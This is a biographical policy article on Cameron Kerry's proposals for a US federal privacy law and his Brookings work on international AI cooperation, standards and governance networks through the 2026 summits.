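Two disputes were blocking a federal privacy law in 2020. One was over preemption, or whether the law would displace state laws on the same subject. The other was over a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies instead of leaving enforcement to government agencies. Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, had drafted a bill that displaced almost all state privacy law and allowed no private lawsuits. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had introduced one that let states go further than the federal law and gave individuals a broad right to sue.

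Kerry and his colleagues proposed a trade. Companies would get mostly uniform national rules, and in return they would accept strong duties and some lawsuits. The preemption half had four parts:

1. **Displacement.** State laws on collecting, processing, sharing and securing personal data would give way where they were "inconsistent" with the federal law, even if they protected people better.
2. **Preservation.** States would keep their general consumer protection, civil rights, contract and tort law, their constitutional law, and their laws on such matters as data breaches and student or library records. State rights to sue over privacy would not be on the protected list.
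3. **FTC rulings.** The FTC could decide whether a state law conflicted with the federal one, and could displace only as much of it as necessary.
4. **Expiry.** After eight years, states could pass stronger laws again if they stated that they meant to supplement the federal one.

If the federal law required consent only for sensitive data, for example, it would probably preempt a state law requiring consent for all data, but a state law on library records would remain in force.

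Kerry's years in cable law influenced the first part, which took the word "inconsistent" from the 1984 cable act. In the authors' experience, most disputes under that act had ended in accommodation. However, the dispute over franchise fees that Kerry wrote about in the 1980s had reached the D.C. Circuit twice. The expiry clause copied a 1996 amendment to the law on credit reports. Industry lobbied to remove that amendment's expiry date, as the authors acknowledged, and Congress removed it in 2003.

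Many privacy advocates opposed preemption because states had acted while Congress had not. They cited Justice Louis Brandeis's description of the states as laboratories for new policy. Kerry and Morris replied in Brookings' *Preemption*, a shorter version of the proposal, that significant preemption was "the price to pay" for strong protection nationwide. Companies wanted uniform rules more than anything else in a bill. Kerry and Morris also argued that waiting for the states would take too long, because it had taken more than 15 years for all 50 to adopt laws as basic as breach notification.

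States have since passed privacy laws fairly quickly, but the laws are uneven. By April 2026, Kerry counted 20 states with comprehensive privacy laws, most of which still let companies set their own limits on data collection through their privacy policies. This supports his warning about patchy protection, but it also means that a federal law overriding state laws would now remove more protections from more people.

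### The compromise on lawsuits

The authors' plan for lawsuits made it easiest to sue over real injuries and hardest to sue over paperwork.

| What the company violated | What a plaintiff would have to show |
| --- | --- |
| Duty of care | That the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Duty of loyalty, and rules on consent, data security and civil rights | Knowing or reckless disregard for privacy or security |
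| Administrative rules, such as those on access requests, risk assessments and privacy officers | Wilful or repeated violations |

Successful plaintiffs would generally recover only their actual losses, plus legal costs. Courts could award up to $1,000 a day without proof of loss, but only for wilful or repeated violations. A single event would not count as repeated just because it affected many people. Without that limit, one day's mistake affecting a million users could cost a company $1 billion.

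Before suing, a person would usually have to complain to the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless delay could cause irreparable harm, as with stalking. A plaintiff who won less in court than the company had offered could be liable for some of the costs. Class actions would face extra requirements from securities law, and plaintiffs could not add state claims to get around the federal limits on damages.

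Kerry and colleagues took seriously businesses' fear that class actions would force them to settle weak claims. They cited a $925 million award in 2019 against ViSalus, a marketing company, under a law on automated calls, and remarked that robocalls were not among the worst invasions of privacy. But they thought a complete ban on lawsuits would leave too many violations unpunished. They wanted the FTC to hire at least 500 more people for privacy work, though the United States would need about 2,500 to match Britain's regulator, which had more than 500 for a fifth of the population. They also rejected a proposal to let people recover damages only after a company had violated a court order, because an order does little for someone whose money an identity thief has already taken.

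In an article for The Hill that June, Kerry argued that each side could probably block the other whatever happened in the coming elections, so neither would get a law without compromising.

Some business opinion has not changed. *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that even limited rights to sue would "open the floodgates" to baseless cases, and that exceptions to preemption defeat its purpose. Kerry's compromise includes both. His procedural filters partly answer the first objection, but he has no answer to the second that would satisfy someone who wants complete uniformity, because he meant to leave the states some room to legislate.

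### The bills of 2022, 2024 and 2026

Congress came closest to a deal of this kind in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have displaced many state laws, given individuals a limited right to sue and barred discriminatory uses of data. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2. In *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, Kerry (2026) recounts that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, declined to bring it to the floor because California's leaders objected to losing parts of their own law. He says he spoke with influential California members who would have defied her if the bill had come to a vote.

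The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 did not get as far. A subcommittee approved it in May, but its Republican sponsor, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then dropped the civil rights provision to satisfy others in her party, and many of its supporters withdrew. Senator Ted Cruz opposed the right to sue, and House Republican leaders made it known that they would not take up the bill. It failed before the full committee could vote in June.

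House Republicans wrote the next bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats and released it in April 2026. It would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions and leave enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general. People could opt out of targeted advertising and the sale of their data, and companies would need consent to process sensitive data. For other data, a company could largely set its own limits by disclosing its purposes. Kerry called reliance on pop-ups and check boxes "thin protection". He took more interest in two provisions that built on his earlier work. One would let the Commerce Department approve industry codes of conduct that companies could follow to comply with the law. The other would give the secretary explicit authority to make international data agreements such as the one with the EU.

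Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, told a House hearing on 3 June that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive data and take away Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy agency, said in a statement quoted by the compliance company Osano that the bill would leave "tens of millions of Americans less protected than they are today". The bill does not let individuals sue, but IAPP's *SECURE Data Act* reports its drafters' reply that most state privacy laws don't either. That is a fair reply on lawsuits, but it does not help residents of states whose protections are stronger than the bill's.

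A narrower bill on children's online safety has made more progress. The House passed it in June 2026, after negotiators agreed on privacy and data-broker provisions, but Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the Senate had a competing bill.

Kerry thought in April that disagreements over a comprehensive privacy law were much wider than in 2020. He saw some chance of a deal in the session after the November elections if Republicans expected to lose control of a chamber and Democrats faced two more years of a presidential veto, but he noted that similar incentives had not produced one in 2022 or 2024. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026.

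## International cooperation on AI and his present role

In early 2020, Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a research institute in Brussels, started the Forum for Cooperation on AI (FCAI), which Kerry leads at Brookings. Its online roundtables have brought together officials from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, and experts from universities, companies and civil society. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) reports 21 sessions by March 2024. China is not a member, though participants often discuss it.

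At the forum's session on 23 July 2026, for example, participants first received a briefing paper on that summer's international AI meetings, with a reading list and five questions. One question was how to set priorities when governments cared most about building up their countries' AI capacity and nearly everyone else cared most about safety. Two panels then discussed the subject under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. On 11 August, Brookings published the briefing and a summary of the discussion as *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

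Anonymity lets officials speak more freely, but readers cannot tell whether a given opinion came from a regulator or a company. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are general donors to Brookings, and the last three have also funded CEPS. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. Still, large technology companies have an obvious interest in one of the forum's main aims, making AI rules more alike across countries.

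### The 2021 plan

In March 2020, Kerry wrote an article with Joshua Meltzer and Alex Engler on the values that the United States and the EU shared in AI policy. In October 2021, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues published the forum's first full plan, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*. At least 60 countries had adopted some kind of AI policy since 2017, but few had turned it into law. Kerry and his colleagues thought rules would be easier to align before they became fixed.

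Much of their case was economic. AI development benefits from scale in data, computing power and talent, so governments that each build everything at home waste money. Different national rules can also force a company to make several versions of one product, which small companies can least afford. Their example was a product that combined a language model built in Canada, a video algorithm trained in Japan and network analysis developed in France. If each country defined AI differently and required its own audit, whoever assembled the product would have to go through several audits.

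They also argued that democracies should work out together how to apply their principles to AI, partly because authoritarian governments such as China's were using it in ways that threatened human rights. They did not want identical laws everywhere, since countries differ in their legal traditions and economies.

Many of their 15 recommendations were modest. Governments would consider international cooperation when drafting their own AI policies, agree on a definition of AI and on how to classify risks, and share the results of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Under the more ambitious recommendations, governments would agree on uses of AI to prohibit, perhaps starting with general "social scoring" of citizens by the state, and would extend trade rules on standards from goods to services.

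The most ambitious proposal was a joint research project on a problem such as climate change or disease, modelled on the CERN physics laboratory or the Human Genome Project. Its results would be open to all participants and to poorer countries. The project would also make governments confront policy differences that they could put off in ordinary diplomatic dialogue. For example, to train a system on hospital records to detect epidemics, they would have to decide which records could cross borders, how to protect patients and who would be responsible for mistakes. The paper acknowledged that nationalism and rivalry between governments had made projects on this scale harder to organise.

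### Technical standards

Kerry's later work gave more weight to technical standards. In October 2023 the forum asked participants which of six kinds of international cooperation on AI was most needed, and more than 40 percent chose standards. The poll is weak evidence of wider opinion, because standards had been a regular subject of the roundtables.

His main example of an important AI standard was ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, on how an organisation should manage the AI systems it develops or uses. It came from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which work through national standards bodies. Such a standard can affect companies in several countries in three steps:

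1. **Drafting.** Experts, mostly from industry, negotiate a text until they reach broad agreement. The AI committee has members from 59 countries.
2. **Use.** Companies decide whether to follow it. A customer may insist on it in a contract.
3. **Law.** A government may write it into regulation, as the US Energy Department did in 2023 with an international standard for testing pumps.

The EU has its own version of the third step. The European Commission can ask European standards bodies for a standard to support a law, and they may adopt an international one, with or without changes. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The EU's AI Act uses this system for "high-risk" AI, which includes programs that help decide whom to hire.

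In Kerry's account, governments should decide what AI systems must not do, and standards can supply reliable ways to check. For example, a Canadian company selling a hiring program in Europe, Japan and the United States would face a different discrimination law in each place. A standard would not change those laws, but with a common method for checking the training data and measuring errors, the company could run one set of tests and show the results to every regulator.

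The division is not that clear, because deciding which errors count as unfair is partly political. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a biased program. Kerry accepted that AI standards mix technical and social questions, which was one of his reasons for wanting more people involved in writing them.

The "small yard" in his title came from Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had described export controls as "a small yard with a high fence". Kerry wanted governments to lead only on a few standards tied to concrete security needs, such as military purchasing, and to work with outside experts even on those. The "big tents" were for all other standards. He saw a different risk in each of the three largest powers.

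| Power | Who does the work | Kerry's concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Industry and other private experts, with NIST as convenor | A broad reading of "national security" could put the government in charge |
| European Union | European standards bodies, sometimes at the Commission's request | The Commission could substitute its own specifications, and non-European companies could lose their votes |
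| China | Mainly industry, under the supervision of ministries | The state could push its own interests, but Western governments could also overreact |

Kerry's account of China relied largely on people who attend standards meetings. They told him that Chinese delegates often contributed useful work, and that weak proposals submitted to please the Chinese government usually failed in committee or in the market. He also cited Matt Sheehan's study of comments sent to NIST, in which most industry respondents did not think China was manipulating the process. Companies that do business in China may have reasons to play the problem down, but they also know the meetings better than most of their critics.

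Kerry cited the Trump administration's restrictions on exports to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, as an example of a government overreacting. The restrictions left American companies unsure whether they could take part in standards meetings that Huawei also attended. People involved said the rules did more to discourage Americans than to weaken Huawei. The Biden administration later loosened the rules, but some forum participants were still uncertain in 2024.

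Most of his recommendations were for the standards bodies. He said they should let the public read important AI standards for free, disclose more about who wrote them, and seek out consumer groups and small companies. Many of these bodies depend on selling their standards, so he suggested read-only access. He thought lack of time and expertise kept non-profit groups away more than fees did, and proposed exploring a new organisation that could represent them and even vote on their behalf. He also asked Congress to approve the administration's request to increase NIST's budget by $358.5 million, or about 29 percent.

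Kerry disclosed that while at the Commerce Department he had "some hand" in the flexible approach of NIST's cybersecurity framework, the model for NIST's later framework on AI risk. This is his own account, and it is more specific than the department's description of his cybersecurity work.

Kerry argued that standards usually adapt faster than legislation, but Europe has since struggled to produce them on time. The Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Tanner and colleagues reported that participants in the July 2026 session, held more than a year after that deadline, counted the approval of the responsible committee's first standard as one of the summer's "wins". The EU had meanwhile postponed the Act's high-risk rules by 16 months. Kerry had warned against rushing the standards, and a poor one might have been worse than a late one,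 but companies and regulators have had to wait.

### Many bodies or one

In February 2025, as governments gathered in Paris for an AI summit, *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) opposed plans to put AI governance under one global institution. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and three founders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

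There is a serious case for an international AI inspectorate. If an AI system could cause harm far from where a company built it, every country's safety would depend on the least careful one. An inspectorate could apply the same tests everywhere and notice when a government ignored a danger. It would also give poorer countries a say in decisions, which they do not have in the G7, the group of seven rich democracies. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) makes a related case for a UN-led roadmap, arguing that uncoordinated initiatives produce incompatible rules and risk keeping AI's benefits unequally shared.

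Kerry and his co-authors replied that AI changes too quickly, and in too many directions, for any single institution to follow. They noted that nuclear energy, unlike AI, was never a general-purpose technology. A global body would also need agreement between the United States and China, which had agreed on little about AI. Smaller groups of similar countries could act sooner and let others join later. If one effort stalled, others would continue, much as internet traffic takes another route when a connection fails.

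Their best example began in the G7, where Japan proposed in 2016 that the group study AI. The work moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The G20 then drew on them for its own declaration. After ChatGPT appeared, Japan used its 2023 presidency of the G7 to start the Hiroshima AI Process. American and European officials agreed to develop a code of conduct, the White House obtained voluntary promises from leading AI companies, and by the end of October the G7 had a code based on those promises. Dozens of other governments later declared their support, and the OECD built a system for companies to report on how they follow the code.

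This was fast by diplomatic standards, but a process that no institution has to maintain is easy to neglect. The Hiroshima reporting system was updated in May 2026, yet the G7 leaders did not mention the process in the texts from their June summit.

The paper's other model was ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet domain names. Kerry took part in changing its governance, first as an official and then as a lawyer at the firm that advised on the new plan. The plan made ICANN's board accountable to internet stakeholders instead of the US government. ICANN shows that an international body can last without governments running it. But it controls a directory that nearly everyone online needs, and no AI forum has anything comparable to withhold. The paper acknowledged that AI raises much broader policy questions than domain names do.

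They also cited Metcalfe's law, which holds that a network's value grows roughly with the square of the number of points in it. Ten organisations can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. More links can spread information faster, but they also mean meetings to attend, and a small country's technology ministry may have only a few people to send. New groups also keep appearing. Lawfare noted that an American-led partnership on technology supply chains and an industry foundation for AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks) started within two days of each other in December 2025.

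Few people expect one institution to do everything. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the UN's advisory body on AI presumed in its first report that there would be several, but did not settle how closely to link them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether any of these institutions should be able to carry out inspections and compel compliance.

Kerry and his co-authors welcomed overlapping efforts as "natural experiments", some of which would fail. That is sensible for problems that governments can correct afterwards, such as a poor labelling rule, but much less so for a catastrophe that leaves no second attempt. The paper mentions existential risk once, remarking that some people in countries with AI associate the technology with it, while most people in countries with little AI see going without the technology as the existential danger. The paper does not give Kerry's own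 estimate of the risk.

### National action and enforcement

Governments that would rather act alone pose a different challenge. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, described a sharp turn since the start of that year towards winning a "global AI race" through national leadership. A government has good reasons to put national action first. It already has courts, regulators and budgets, it can act without waiting for rivals, and a country that leads in the technology will have more influence over any later agreement.

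Kerry and his colleagues accepted that individual countries would handle much of the response to AI's risks, but argued that companies could move work to countries with weaker rules and that governments might compete to loosen theirs. They also argued that differences between national laws would raise costs and make cross-border risks harder to supervise.

Kerry has since applied a similar argument to American policy. After the US government held back new models made by the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in the title of a July 2026 piece that the embargo "scorches its hopes to export American AI". Participants in that month's forum session reported that many countries in the American-led supply chain partnership wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to advanced American models.

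Enforcement is the harder problem for Kerry, because neither the G7 nor the OECD can fine a company that ignores the Hiroshima code. Tom Wheeler, also at Brookings, called for enforceable standards in a July 2026 article, *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable*. Kerry's work contains a partial answer, since governments can write voluntary standards into binding law and put commitments into trade agreements. Public reporting also makes it easier to see which companies keep their promises.

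All of these depend on national governments, so the network has little power over a company whose own government declines to act. A central body would not necessarily do better. The IAEA has inspectors and the backing of a treaty, but North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons.

### The summits of 2026

The August 2026 commentary, which Kerry wrote with Brooke Tanner, Elham Tabassi, Andrea Renda and Andrew Wyckoff, covers a summer in which the network of AI forums grew and also began to split. Its main events were these:

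| Meeting | Result |
| --- | --- |
| G7 summit, Évian, 15–17 June | Leaders met AI executives and adopted nine declarations, including one on children's safety online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, 25–26 June | Ten new partners joined the American-led group on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, for a total of 24 |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, 6–7 July | All 193 member states met on AI for the first time alongside companies, researchers and civil society |
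| World AI Conference, Shanghai, 17–20 July | 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization |

At the Geneva meeting, a UN scientific panel of 40 experts presented its first report. The panel found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, and that AI agents were improving faster than reliable ways to control them. Its chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

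Forum participants were sceptical of both the American and the Chinese groups. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined the Chinese organisation, and some questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. Several feared that the two groups together would encourage countries to think in terms of rival camps. Tanner and colleagues also recorded a warning that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. The 2021 report had warned of a similar split, with one set of AI standards centred on China and another on the West.

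Such a split would weaken the argument for networks, because overlapping organisations provide a backup only if information and agreements can pass between them, which two closed groups would not allow. One speaker saw the UN as the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing bodies without creating new frameworks. That is close to Kerry's position, but the speaker cannot be identified because of the anonymity rule. Participants generally agreed that AI systems need more independent testing, beyond that done by government safety institutes, and that more data is needed on what happens once people use the systems.

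American policy had also moved away from his advice on NIST. The commentary says a June 2026 executive order on early government access to advanced models put the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead and left NIST "relegated to a consultative role".

### Present posts

Kerry still holds the Tisch fellowship in the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings. As of July 2026, his Brookings profile lists two projects he leads, The Privacy Debate and the FCAI, and a seat on the board of the National Archives Foundation.

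He co-wrote Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape*, published in July 2026. It followed a forum session that discussed the "anchors and hooks" framework, one of three tools that the non-profit Partnership on AI has proposed for making sense of the many AI policy initiatives. He also moderates public events, including a Brookings panel on international engagement whose speakers argued that countries seeking control over their own AI need to cooperate more with others.
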